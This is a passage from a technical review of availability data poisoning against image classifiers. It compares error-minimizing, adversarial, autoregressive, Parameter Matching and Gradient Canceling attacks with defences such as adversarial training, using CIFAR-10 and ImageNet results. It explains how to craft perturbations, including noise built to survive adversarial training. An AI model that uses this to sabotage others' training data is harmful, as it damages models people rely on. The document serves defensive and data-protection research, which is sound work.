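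The exception is less damaging to the general idea of shortcuts, because a convolutional network can still detect autoregressive noise. The small filters described earlier give zero wherever the noise obeys its rule. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues choose rules whose coefficients add up to one, so the filter's entries, including the final −1, add up to zero. A flat area of the picture, such as clear sky, then also gives zero and does not hide the noise. Halving the noise leaves a zero response at zero, which helps explain why the attack still works with a smaller perturbation budget.

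The 2023 paper suggests that effective noise has to be simple, though not necessarily linear. Whether a pattern is simple depends on the network trained on it. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different depths on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The two smallest had only fully connected layers, and another was LeNet-5, an early convolutional network.

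| Victim | Clean | Error-minimizing | Adversarial | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 56.15% | 32.50% | 55.78% | 56.75% |
| Three layers | 62.12% | 28.54% | 61.03% | 62.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% | 31.38% | 73.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 11.21% | 17.41% |

Autoregressive noise had no effect on the fully connected networks, which have no sliding filters to detect it. Adversarial noise hardly affected them either, although Yu and colleagues had found it almost perfectly separable. A shortcut that is easy to detect in the noise alone can evidently be hard to find when the noise is combined with a much stronger image. The deeper networks may also be the only ones that use the subtle features that a ResNet-18 surrogate adds to the images.

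Zhu and colleagues use a similar result to argue against the linear-shortcut explanation. Linear classifiers trained on poisoned images still classified more than 30% of clean test images correctly, while some deep networks fell to about 10%. A linear shortcut might be expected to reduce the linear classifier's accuracy most, but that classifier reaches only about 40% even without poisoning, so it has less accuracy to lose. The result shows that separable noise harms some models more than others, but it doesn't show that shortcuts are unimportant.

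### What poisoned networks still learn

A network can learn useful features and still misclassify images, because its last layer may turn those features into the wrong class scores. To test the features separately, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after every epoch of training on poisoned data, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. A network with random weights reached 35.97% accuracy when its last layer was retrained the same way.

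| Noise in the training data | Best accuracy with a new last layer | Gain over random features |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 69.99% | 34.02 points |
| Random, one pattern per class | 66.79% | 30.82 points |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% | 22.76 points |
| Neural tangent | 57.12% | 21.15 points |
| Synthetic separable | 43.31% | 7.34 points |
| Error-minimizing, one pattern per image | 39.56% | 3.59 points |
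| Error-minimizing, one pattern per class | 34.09% | −1.88 points |

The results at the two ends of the table fit the explanations given so far. Adversarial poisoning teaches the victim real features under the wrong labels, and a new last layer can reassign the labels. The features improved during training on the poisoned data, while ordinary test accuracy sank below chance. Error-minimizing noise leaves features barely better than random ones, as one would expect if the network had learned mostly to recognize the noise.

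When the poison was autoregressive noise or one random pattern per class, the victim network's features were most useful in the early epochs and then deteriorated. These networks seem to have learned from the image content first and shifted to the noise later. A shortcut can therefore take hold later in training and displace features that the network has already learned.

The figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from any epoch on the test set. They also don't show that the poisoned images were worth having. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 images, the same number used to train the new last layers, and it reached 82.30%. The experiment is more worrying for privacy than for competition, because a data owner may want a network to retain nothing about the protected pictures, and a low test score does not guarantee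 that.

### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues try to explain all of these attacks with one quantity, the mutual information between the features a victim network computes from clean images and those it computes from poisoned ones. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another, and is zero when the two are independent. If it is low, knowing what the network detects in poisoned images helps little in predicting what it will detect in clean ones.

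Mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so the features were first projected onto single dimensions. With the estimator used for the main results, mutual information was 0.7122 for clean training data and 0.6747 for random noise. Among the established attacks, it ranged from 0.6400 for error-minimizing noise down to 0.5622 for autoregressive noise. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar overall trend.

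Across ten kinds of noise, the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean that ranking the noise by either measure gave the same order. But the ten include harmless random noise at one end and Zhu and colleagues' own attack, designed to lower mutual information, at the other. Without those two, the correlation calculated from their figures is 0.57, which could be due to chance with only eight attacks. Mutual information seems more useful for distinguishing working attacks from harmless noise than for ranking the attacks that work.

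Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on mutual information while crafting two older kinds of noise, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes mutual information deliberately. With error-minimizing noise, mutual information fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336 and the victim's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. With adversarial poisoning, accuracy had little room to fall and went from 11.21% to 10.01%. The penalty may have changed other properties of the noise too, but the results fit the prediction that lower mutual information reduces accuracy.

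Their own attack, MI-UE, lowers mutual information indirectly, by making the features of all poisoned images in a class as alike as possible. The justification is an upper bound. If the features in each class y roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution with covariance matrix Σ_y, which describes how widely they spread, then

```
mutual information   ≤   ½ × average over y of log det Σ_y   +   remaining terms
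```

The determinant det Σ_y shrinks as the features bunch together, so tighter classes lower the first term. One of the remaining terms depends on how the poisoner makes the noise and how the victim trains. Zhu and colleagues treat this term as constant when both are fixed, but a new attack changes how the noise is made. The bound therefore gives a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it will work. In practice it worked very well, leaving a ResNet-18 with 9.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the two-layer network, which several other attacks had not harmed, with 17.82%.

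The mutual information account has more trouble explaining accuracy below chance. Suppose a victim network responded to every clean frog as it does to a poisoned cat, and matched each of the other clean classes to a different wrong class, one to one. Its accuracy would be zero, but its features for a clean image would still reveal which class of features the poisoned version produces. Mutual information would remain high because it does not depend on whether the labels are right. This may be why adversarial poisoning did more damage than autoregressive noise in Zhu and colleagues' test while lowering mutual information less.

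### Do poisoned networks become more linear?

Liu, Chen and Zhang, who craft perturbations using only a linear classifier, propose that such noise makes a deep network behave more like a linear model. Feng and colleagues similarly attributed the success of DeepConfuse to linearity inside deep networks in 2019. This would explain why a surrogate that can barely classify CIFAR-10 produces noise that ruins much better networks. The poisoner would only need to supply a pattern that a linear model can use, and the victim network would lose the more complicated computations that make it accurate.

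Linearization may describe what happens under attacks with linearly separable noise, but it cannot be the whole explanation. A deep network that had turned into an ordinary linear classifier should still do about as well as one. Zhu and colleagues' linear classifiers scored above 30% after training on poisoned data, and deep networks trained on such data often score much lower. Autoregressive noise also works on deep networks, although a linear classifier can hardly separate it by class.

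### DeepConfuse and gradient alignment

On CIFAR-10, the evidence mainly suggests that a network trained on DeepConfuse images learns the noise as a shortcut. The noise is perfectly separable, the network can classify it without the picture, and accuracy on clean images stays above chance. Feng and colleagues do not report a test of how far the noise overrides the picture, such as adding the noise made for a truck to a photograph of a frog and checking which label the network predicts.

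A shortcut alone cannot explain the MNIST results, because the victim scored far below chance on clean digits. In the version of the attack that shifts labels by one, the victim classified most clean 1s as "2", so the training images labelled "2" must have shared some feature with clean 1s. The weights of the linear SVM trained on perturbed digits pointed away from the normal digit shapes, which suggests reversed features, and were concentrated in the empty corners, which suggests a shortcut. The much larger perturbation budget on MNIST may have allowed both.

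For gradient alignment, the evidence is only indirect. Yu and colleagues include the attack in their comparison of accuracies but not in their separability test, and neither Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues include it. Its objective favours reversed features, because it rewards training steps that make the surrogate worse at recognising clean images. In the logistic regression example, the same objective also produced perfectly separable noise. But a real network poisoned by gradient alignment still classifies about half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it must still use much of each image in the ordinary way. The separability test would be an easy first check, since it needs only the perturbed images, their originals and a linear classifier.

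## What happens when only part of the training set is poisoned?

Most availability attacks do little harm once a modest share of the training images is clean. On CIFAR-10, these attacks can bring accuracy close to chance when the poisoner perturbs every image. When a tenth of the images are clean, the same attacks leave accuracy between 70 and 89%, and when half are clean, accuracy is about 90%. The victim could usually reach about the same accuracy by training on the clean images alone. The attacks are therefore poorly suited to sabotage, because a saboteur seldom controls a whole training set. They may still help a data owner protect their images, because adding the perturbed images to the clean ones does little to improve the victim's model.

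### Harm and lack of benefit

Success means different things for a saboteur and for a data owner who only wants to keep others from profiting. In both cases, the baseline is the accuracy the victim would get by training on the clean images alone. The saboteur succeeds if training on the mixture of clean and poisoned images gives a lower accuracy than that. The owner only needs the mixture to give about the same accuracy, since the poisoned images are then worthless to the victim.

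Huang and colleagues made this comparison for error-minimizing noise, and Fowl and colleagues made it for adversarial poisoning, which uses ordinary adversarial examples with their original labels. Both teams trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Share poisoned | Clean part alone | Clean and poisoned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% |
| Error-minimizing | 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% |
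| Error-minimizing | 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% |
| Error-minimizing | 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% |
| Adversarial | 20% | 93.90% | 93.65% |
| Adversarial | 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| Adversarial | 80% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| Adversarial | 90% | 82.30% | 85.34% |

With error-minimizing noise, training on the mixture always gave slightly higher accuracy than training on the clean part alone. Adversarial poisoning lowered accuracy by only about a quarter of a point when 20 or 50% of the images were poisoned. At 90%, the poisoned images raised accuracy by 3 points, so deleting those 45,000 of the 50,000 images would do more damage than poisoning them.

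The poison does better on the owner's measure, which is how much of the benefit of clean images the victim still gets from the poisoned versions. Adding the other 45,000 images clean would have raised accuracy from 82.30% to 94.56%, a gain of 12.3 points. Adding the poisoned versions raised it by 3 points, about a quarter as much. With 80% of the images poisoned, the poisoned versions provided only a twentieth of the benefit, whereas those made with error-minimizing noise provided about a quarter.

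The two teams' clean-only figures for 10,000 images differ by 3.6 points, more than most of the effects in the table, so comparisons are safer within one team's results than between teams.

Fowl and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. With 10% clean data, adding the poisoned images raised accuracy from 45.18% to 47.81%. With 50% clean data, adding them lowered accuracy from 62.79% to 61.20%, the largest drop in their tests with partly poisoned training sets.

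Newer attacks come closer to making the poisoned images useless for training. Li and colleagues report that BAIT's poisoned images slightly lower accuracy at shares of 10 to 30% and raise it a little at higher shares, though by less than the attacks they compare it with. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports that, at most shares, training on the mixture with its method gives the accuracy closest to that of training on the clean images alone.

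### DeepConfuse on mixed data

Feng and colleagues varied the share of perturbed images in 2019, at several perturbation budgets, and compared the results with random label flipping. They plotted the accuracies as curves without discussing them. Yu and Sakuma later published figures for DeepConfuse at a budget of 25/255, about three times the usual one:

| Dataset | 40% poisoned | 60% | 80% | 100% |
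|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 94.3% | 94.4% | 93.4% | 23.5% |

On CIFAR-10, replacing a fifth of DeepConfuse's poisoned images with clean ones raised accuracy by more than 70 points, to 86.4%, even though the perturbations were large enough to see. A network trained on 10,000 clean images alone reaches about the same accuracy, so the remaining poisoned images did little or no harm.

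### Why a few clean images are enough

Huang and colleagues plotted accuracy during training for the 80% case. A network trained only on the poisoned images learned almost nothing useful. A network trained only on the clean 20% did well, and adding the poisoned images hardly changed its accuracy during training. They conclude that the noise still keeps the network from learning from the images that carry it, but that the clean images are enough to train a good model.

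The cross-entropy loss may explain how this happens. For each image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. Suppose 45,000 images carry noise that gives away the label and soon reach p = 0.99, while 5,000 clean images are still at p = 0.5. The gradient sizes then add up to 450 for the poisoned images and 2,500 for the clean ones, so the clean tenth of the data supplies about 85% of the total. The network can reduce its loss on the clean images only by learning from the pictures themselves.

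Yu and Sakuma give a more general reason. The poisoner wants a high loss on clean images, but a victim that also trains on some clean images directly minimises the loss on images of the same kind, so the inner and outer goals of the bilevel problem partly conflict. Yu and Sakuma added clean images to the simulated training of earlier attacks, but this did not make the attacks effective.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) shows theoretically that perturbing only some of the images can still increase the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. However, the calculation covers the training images and does not measure the victim's accuracy on clean test images.

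### The last tenth

Most of the damage appears only when the poisoner perturbs almost all of the training set. Liu and colleagues, who developed the linear-classifier attack PIL, tested six other attacks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the training data poisoned. The last column repeats their results for full poisoning.

| Attack | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ensemble protection | 90.01% | 85.70% | 82.47% | 8.94% |
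| Adversarial, class-targeted | 89.79% | 83.92% | 80.40% | 19.11% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 89.03% | 79.80% | 74.86% | 23.24% |
| Synthetic noise | 88.74% | 81.62% | 74.30% | 23.92% |
| Error-minimizing | 89.45% | 82.15% | 70.37% | 24.82% |
| Neural tangent | 89.61% | 81.13% | 71.49% | 30.22% |

The ranking of methods by damage at 90% poisoning is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking at 100%. Self-ensemble protection did the most damage at 100% and the least at 90%. This may be because a network trained on adversarial poisons learns features but attaches the wrong labels to them, which clean images can correct, whereas a network trained on error-minimizing noise still has to learn nearly everything from the clean images.

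Error-minimizing noise and the neural tangent attack may do real harm when 90% of the training set is poisoned. Accuracy under both attacks is more than 10 points below the 82.30% that Fowl and colleagues got from 5,000 clean images. But Liu and colleagues used a somewhat weaker training routine and give no clean-only figures for comparison. Their results also vary by a few points for no clear reason. With robust error-minimizing noise, for example, accuracy rises from 83.13% to 86.93% when the poisoned share goes up from 60% to 70%.

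*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) poisons up to 95% of the training set, using augmented versions of error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisoning. At 95%, the victim has only 2,500 clean images but still reaches 75.6 to 84.2% accuracy. Because even a small number of clean images undoes most of the damage, an owner who wants to ruin the victim's model has to perturb each new image before anyone can copy it.

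### Poisoning a whole class

Partial poisoning works much better when the poisoned part contains every image of one class. Huang and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to all the bird pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set and left the other nine classes clean. The trained network misclassified most clean birds, and nearly all of them when every training bird carried the same noise pattern. It still recognised the other classes and seldom mistook them for birds. Poisoning the four vehicle classes together gave a similar result.

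When every bird image in the training set is poisoned, the clean images cannot make up for the poisoned ones, because none shows a bird. Poisoning a whole class in this way suits a person who wants to keep a face-recognition system from learning their face, as long as no clean photographs of them reach the training set. Friends who post unperturbed pictures of that person could remove the protection.

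Partial poisoning also works less well when a system compares faces instead of naming them. In Huang and colleagues' test with 50 protected people, the network seldom named them correctly, but it could still tell fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to describe faces from the other 10,525 people. Perturbing the whole collection almost eliminated this ability. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321.

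### Steering the victim towards a bad model

Yu and Sakuma designed their Parameter Matching Attack for training sets that mix clean and poisoned data. The poisoner chooses a model that performs badly, called the destination model, and looks for perturbations that lead the victim's training to similar weights, rather than directly raising the loss on clean images.

The poisoner makes the destination model by giving the images it controls random wrong labels and training on them together with some correctly labelled clean images. A second network trains on the same clean images and on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The two networks train side by side. After each training step, the poisoner adjusts the perturbations to bring the second network closer to the destination model:

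```
second network:       θ(t+1)   =  θ(t)   −  α · [ g_poisoned(δ)  +  g_clean ]
destination model:    θ′(t+1)  =  θ′(t)  −  α · [ g_mislabelled  +  g_clean ]

minimise over δ:      ‖ θ′(t+1) − θ(t+1) ‖²  /  ‖ θ′(t+1) − θ′(t) ‖²
```

Each g is a training gradient on one group of images, and α is the step size. The division keeps the objective from shrinking late in training, when the weights change little. Like DeepConfuse, the attack accounts for only the next training step.

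The formulas also show how the attack resembles gradient alignment. If both networks have the same weights before a step, the clean gradients cancel and the numerator becomes α² · ‖g_poisoned(δ) − g_mislabelled‖². The poisoner then matches the gradient of correctly labelled, perturbed images to that of mislabelled ones in both length and direction. This removes the conflict with the victim's clean images, at least for that step.

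The results on CIFAR-10 depend strongly on the budget. The victim was a ResNet-18, which reached about 94% accuracy on clean data, and the poisoner did not know which clean images the victim would use.

| Budget | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

With a perturbation limit of 25/255, the attack lowered accuracy by 22 points when 40% of the data was poisoned and by 34 points when 80% was. In the same test, the best of the seven earlier attacks left the victim model with 86.4% accuracy at 80% poisoning. At that level, the new attack also reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a VGG16 and a DenseNet-121 to between 54.8% and 62.6%.

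Part of the 34-point drop comes from the victim having fewer clean images, because Yu and Sakuma compare every poisoned share with the same baseline, training on clean data only. With 80% poisoned, the victim had at most 10,000 clean images. Fowl and colleagues' networks reached 87.90% accuracy with 10,000 clean images and 82.30% with 5,000, so the attack itself probably lowered the victim's accuracy by between 20 and 30 points. The earlier attacks did no real harm at this share.

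At the usual budget of 8/255, the same comparison goes against the attack. The victim reached 90.9% accuracy, more than expected from training on its clean images alone, so the poisoned images apparently helped it. The attack therefore needs perturbations of up to 25 brightness levels to succeed, and people may notice changes that large.

Yu and Sakuma consider a minimum poisoned share of 40% reasonable for an owner. To get below it, the victim would have to find more than 1.5 times as many clean images as it took from the owner, and could then do without the owner's images. This argument does not help a saboteur, whose victim may already have a large clean collection.

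### A minimum dose for given weights

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much poison an attacker needs in order to produce one particular set of bad weights. In their setting, the attacker leaves the victim's clean data alone and adds new points to it. Let r be the number of poisoned points per clean point. Training can settle at the target weights only if the total gradient there is zero:

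```
average gradient on clean points   +   r × average gradient on poisoned points   =   0
```

The clean data pull the model away from bad weights, so the poisoned points have to pull back equally hard. For logistic regression, there is a limit to how hard one point can pull. Let t be a point's score under the target weights, positive if the model classifies it correctly. Multiplying the point's gradient by the target weights gives −t/(1 + eᵗ), which is never below −0.28. A point that the target model gets wrong pulls in the same direction as the clean data, and a point that it gets right with great confidence hardly pulls at all. The attacker therefore needs

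```
r   ≥   τ   =   ( average of −t/(1 + eᵗ) over the clean points )  /  0.28
```

In the earlier logistic regression example, the poisoned model gave every clean image a score of −1.03, so the average is 0.76 and τ is about 2.7. To reach the same weights by adding points to the clean data, an attacker would need at least 2.7 poisoned points per clean image, whatever those points look like.

The threshold τ depends on the target model's weights, so two models with the same accuracy can have different thresholds. Halving all the weights in the example leaves every prediction wrong but makes the model less confident, and τ falls to about 1.2. An attacker below the threshold for one bad model may therefore be able to reach another.

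For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues chose target weights that lower accuracy by 21.69 points from 94.95%, and calculated a threshold of 1.29 added points per clean image. With 35,000 clean training images, that is about 45,000 added points, or 56% of the mixed set. They calculated this threshold with the formula for two classes, which they found more indicative in practice. The limit they prove for ten classes is about a quarter as high.

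They then optimised the pixels of the added points to cancel the clean gradient, an attack they call Gradient Canceling, and retrained the network.

| Poisoned points per clean image | Gradient Canceling | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −13.73 points | −6.01 points |
| 0.1 | −16.40 points | −7.62 points |
| 1 | −18.33 points | −9.80 points |
| 1.29 | −19.98 points | Not reported |

The poison accounts for all of these drops, because the victim keeps all its clean images. Adding 3% poison lowers accuracy by nearly 14 points, far more than any attack with small perturbations achieves at a similar share. The last column also gives a rare test of gradient alignment on mixed data, in which the victim kept about 85% accuracy even with as many poisoned points as clean ones.

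Gradient Canceling does not limit how much a poisoned point may differ from a natural image, so it isn't suited to protecting photographs that people want to look at. On MNIST, restricting pixel values to the range found in the clean data cut the accuracy loss for logistic regression at 3% poison from 22.79 to 11.28 points. The attacker also has to know the victim's architecture and clean training data.

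### Poisoning every training step

An attacker who can watch training and intervene throughout needs much less poison. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the attacker the victim's current weights and update rule, along with a separate set of similar images. At every step, the attacker may add a few new images, with any labels, to the batch.

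The attack builds on distributed training, where many computers send gradients to a central model and a malicious one can send any gradient. The attacker first calculates a harmful gradient and then searches for images that would produce it. Researchers call this search gradient inversion, and have used it to reconstruct private training images from their gradients. The search may have no exact solution, because each image has only 3,072 pixel values to adjust and the gradient has an entry for every weight.

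With plain gradient descent and 1% poison in each batch, accuracy fell to chance in three of four training runs on CIFAR-10. The most effective harmful gradient was the average clean gradient shifted by a carefully chosen multiple of its normal variation.

The poisoned 1% consists of new images at every step, so over the full 50 passes through the data the attacker would supply about half as many different images as the training set contains. The network was also small and reached only about 67% validation accuracy when trained normally with Adam.

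The attack failed to ruin the network when the victim used Adam, which rescales the gradients. Even with 20% poison, the best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 62.1%, although the network took 22 passes to reach it instead of 4. The attack was also weaker when each poisoned image had to stay close to a real one. Bouaziz and colleagues call their assumptions impractical for now. An attacker who puts images online for a scraper to collect can't see the victim's weights or replace the images after each training step.

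## Can the victim recover the lost accuracy?

The victim can usually recover most of it. On CIFAR-10, at least one published defence brings accuracy back above 80% for DeepConfuse and for nearly all of the simpler attacks, compared with about 94% after normal training on clean images. For gradient alignment, the published figures cover only defences that failed. Poisoners have responded with perturbations that resist particular defences, but other defences have worked against most of these. (A "defence" here is anything the victim does to undo the poisoning, even when the poisoner is the one protecting its data.)

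### Three defences that failed against gradient alignment

In the paper on proprietary data, Fowl and colleagues tried three defences on a ResNet-18 trained on images that gradient alignment had perturbed by up to 8/255.

| Defence | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.82% |
| Differentially private training | 44.18% |
| Random noise | 48.36% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 24.26% |

Differentially private training shortens long gradients to a fixed length and adds random noise, so no single training image can influence the weights much. This should help when only a few images are poisoned, but when all of them are, the model can still learn what the perturbations have in common. The test was also weak, because the noise was only a hundredth of the maximum gradient length, far less than a formal privacy guarantee usually needs. More noise would have lowered accuracy even without poisoning.

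The second defence adds random noise, as large as the poisoner's perturbations, to the training images. This raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which is less than the unexplained differences between the paper's baselines.

Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, lowered the accuracy of the victim's model by 20 points. A blur with a radius of 2 pixels removes a lot of detail from a picture only 32 pixels wide. Fowl and colleagues do not report what the same blur does to a network trained on clean images, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with the poison.

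They did not test defences that detect and delete suspicious images. Those defences assume that most of the training data are clean and that the poisoned images stand out, which isn't true when the poisoner has perturbed everything.

Three months later, in the paper on adversarial examples, Fowl and colleagues tested more defences against class-targeted adversarial poisoning, which leaves an undefended ResNet-18 at 7.25% accuracy. Smoothing reached 11.94% and random noise 6.55%. Three popular augmentations also helped little: cutting a patch out of each image gave 8.11%, pasting in a patch from another image 10.09%, and blending pairs of images 15.86%. Private training reached 24.61%. Only adversarial training worked, reaching 83.01%.

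### Why adversarial training works

People developed adversarial training to make networks resist adversarial examples. At every training step, the victim uses projected gradient descent to find the small change to each image that currently hurts the network most, and trains on the changed image:

```
minimise over θ:   Σᵢ  [ maximum over aᵢ, within ±r, of  L( F(x̂ᵢ + aᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) ]
```

Here x̂ᵢ is the image as the victim received it, aᵢ is the victim's own perturbation and r is the training radius. Adversarial poisoning also makes a network train on adversarial examples, but its perturbations stay fixed throughout training, so the network can learn them as features of each class. The victim's perturbations change whenever the network starts to rely on something fragile.

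Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, gave a simple reason to expect this to defeat availability attacks. The poisoner moved each clean image xᵢ by at most ε to get x̂ᵢ, so the clean image lies within ε of the poisoned copy. If the victim searches everything within ε of the copy for the highest loss, the clean image is among the candidates, and therefore

```
L( F(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )   ≤   maximum over a, within ±ε, of  L( F(x̂ᵢ + a; θ), yᵢ )
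```

Suppose the poisoner raised a pixel from 120 to 128. With a radius of 8, the victim's search covers every value from 120 to 136, including the original 120. With a radius of 4, it covers only 124 to 132, which excludes the original, so the inequality may fail.

Averaging the inequality over all images bounds the loss on the clean data by the loss that adversarial training minimises. This bound holds however the poisoner chose the perturbations, so it covers DeepConfuse, gradient alignment and any future attack that stays within ε. The victim doesn't need to know which attack was used, but does need some idea of ε.

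The inequality helps only if the victim can get the worst-case loss low, which is harder with a larger radius. Even then, it covers only the clean versions of the training images, so high accuracy also depends on how well the network generalises from those to new images.

The logistic regression example used earlier for gradient alignment shows what changes inside the model. The poisoned images, multiplied by the label, had one strong feature at 0.97 and 10,000 weak features at −0.01, down from 0.02 in the clean images. With a training radius of 0.03, the victim's search can move each weak feature anywhere from −0.04 to 0.02. Because that range includes both signs, any weight on a weak feature raises the worst-case loss, and the best weight is zero. The strong feature stays between 0.94 and 1.00, so the model learns to use only that feature and classifies clean images correctly.

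A radius just above 0.01, a third of the poisoner's budget, would be enough here. With a radius of 0.002, the weak features would always stay negative, the model would keep using them in reverse, and clean images would still score about −0.63.

Tao and colleagues prove a similar result for a statistical version of this example. They also analyse the opposite attack, which strengthens the weak features so that the model relies on them too much. If the poisoner raises the features' strength from 0.02 to 0.06, a training radius of 0.04 brings their worst-case strength back to 0.02, and the model still uses them but relies on them less. The defence can therefore work against both shortcuts and wrong-class features.

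The experiments also suggest that the victim can often use a radius smaller than the poisoner's budget. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best radius was about 0.4 against optimised patterns shared by a whole class and about 0.25 against noise computed separately for each image. A radius of 0.1 was enough to undo most of the damage from random class-wise patterns.

### What the recovery costs

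Tao and colleagues tested the defence on DeepConfuse, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 for both the budget and the training radius.

| Training method | Clean training images | DeepConfuse images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.62% | 15.76% |
| With random noise | 94.26% | 17.10% |
| Adversarial | 85.18% | 82.84% |
| Friendly adversarial | 87.43% | 85.51% |

(Friendly adversarial training is a variant that uses milder adversarial examples.) With either kind of adversarial training, the poison lowers the victim's accuracy by only about 2 points. Most of the remaining gap to 94.62% comes from the defence, since adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data too. The poisoner's effort is therefore largely wasted. Tao and colleagues needed 7,412 minutes, or 5.1 days, to prepare the DeepConfuse perturbations, which agrees with the lower end of Fowl and colleagues' estimate.

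No comparable figure exists for gradient alignment, though Fowl and colleagues write that adversarial training also mitigates this earlier attack of theirs. The inequality applies to any attack within the budget, including gradient alignment, so accuracy seems likely to recover to the low 80s.

Adversarial training needs about eleven times as much computation per weight update as ordinary training, because the search for perturbations typically takes ten gradient steps per batch. It can also reduce accuracy severely on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy drops from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training on clean images, and they expect a larger drop with poisoned images. A company that protects its data may be content with this, because a competitor that needs eleven times the computation to train a less accurate model is still at a disadvantage.

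But a much smaller radius may be enough, and it lowers accuracy far less. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) varied the radius while keeping every attack's budget at 8/255. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows their own attack, which they built to withstand this defence.

| Training radius | Clean images | Error-minimizing | Adversarial, class-targeted | Neural tangent | Robust error-minimizing |
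|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 16.27% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 41.53% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 85.13% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 89.41% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 88.96% | 48.16% |

Adversarial training with a radius of a single brightness level undid adversarial poisoning almost completely, leaving the victim only 2.5 points below normal training on clean data. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the same radius raised accuracy from 9.10% to 75.14% for adversarial poisoning and from 1.26% to 74.88% for error-minimizing noise, compared with 80.66% for ordinary training on clean images. Against these attacks, the victim can therefore avoid the severe loss of accuracy that Fowl and colleagues describe, but only with extra computation. Fu and colleagues recreated the rival attacks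 themselves, except for the neural tangent attack, for which they used the official code, so the poisons may be somewhat weaker than the originals.

### Noise made to survive adversarial training

Ordinary error-minimizing noise makes each image easy to fit, but the victim's worst-case search makes it hard again. Fu and colleagues therefore look for noise that keeps the loss low even after that search. They call it robust error-minimizing noise, and it adds a third level to the original objective:

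```
minimise over θ:   Σᵢ  min over δᵢ, within ±ε,  of  max over aᵢ, within ±ρ,  of  L( F(xᵢ + δᵢ + aᵢ; θ), yᵢ )
```

The poisoner chooses the noise δ, guesses that the victim trains with radius ρ, and expects the response a. The guess ρ must be smaller than the poisoner's own budget ε. Otherwise the response could be a = −δ, which cancels the noise and restores the clean image. The worst-case loss could then never fall below the ordinary loss on the clean image, so the noise would hide nothing. This is Tao and colleagues' inequality from the poisoner's side. Fu and colleagues found that ρ = ε/2 worked best overall.

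The method also averages over random crops and flips while it crafts the noise. Without this step, the protection disappears. At a training radius of 4/255, the victim reached 89.41% accuracy instead of 48.16%.

Making this noise for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for the ordinary version. For each batch, the poisoner takes ten steps on the noise. Each step averages over five random crops or flips, and each of those needs its own ten-step search for the worst case. That adds up to at least 500 gradient calculations before each update to the surrogate's weights.

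In the table above, the noise remains effective at small radii but weakens faster as the radius grows. The victim's accuracy rose by about 5 points between radii of 2/255 and 3/255, and by 12 points between 3/255 and 4/255. The tests stop at 4/255, half of the noise's budget, so they don't cover the radii where Tao and colleagues' argument applies. A second set of tests, with a budget of 16/255, also stopped at half the budget, where the victim reached 36.37% accuracy.

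A victim can also get around the noise without a larger radius, by using a different network or by blurring the images first. Fu and colleagues crafted the noise on a ResNet-18, and a DenseNet-121 trained with a radius of 4/255 reached 81.48%, compared with 83.27% on clean images. With the 16/255 noise and a radius of 8/255, averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 36.37% to 68.70%, not far below the 74.74% it reached on clean images blurred the same way.

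Clean data also weaken the noise, as they do other attacks. When a fifth of the training images were clean, adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 reached 88.09% accuracy using all the images and 79.41% using only the clean ones, so the protected images still helped the victim.

### Compression, greyscale and purification

A victim can also try to remove the perturbations before or during training, which usually takes less compute than adversarial training. Image Shortcut Squeezing, a 2023 defence, does this with ordinary image processing.

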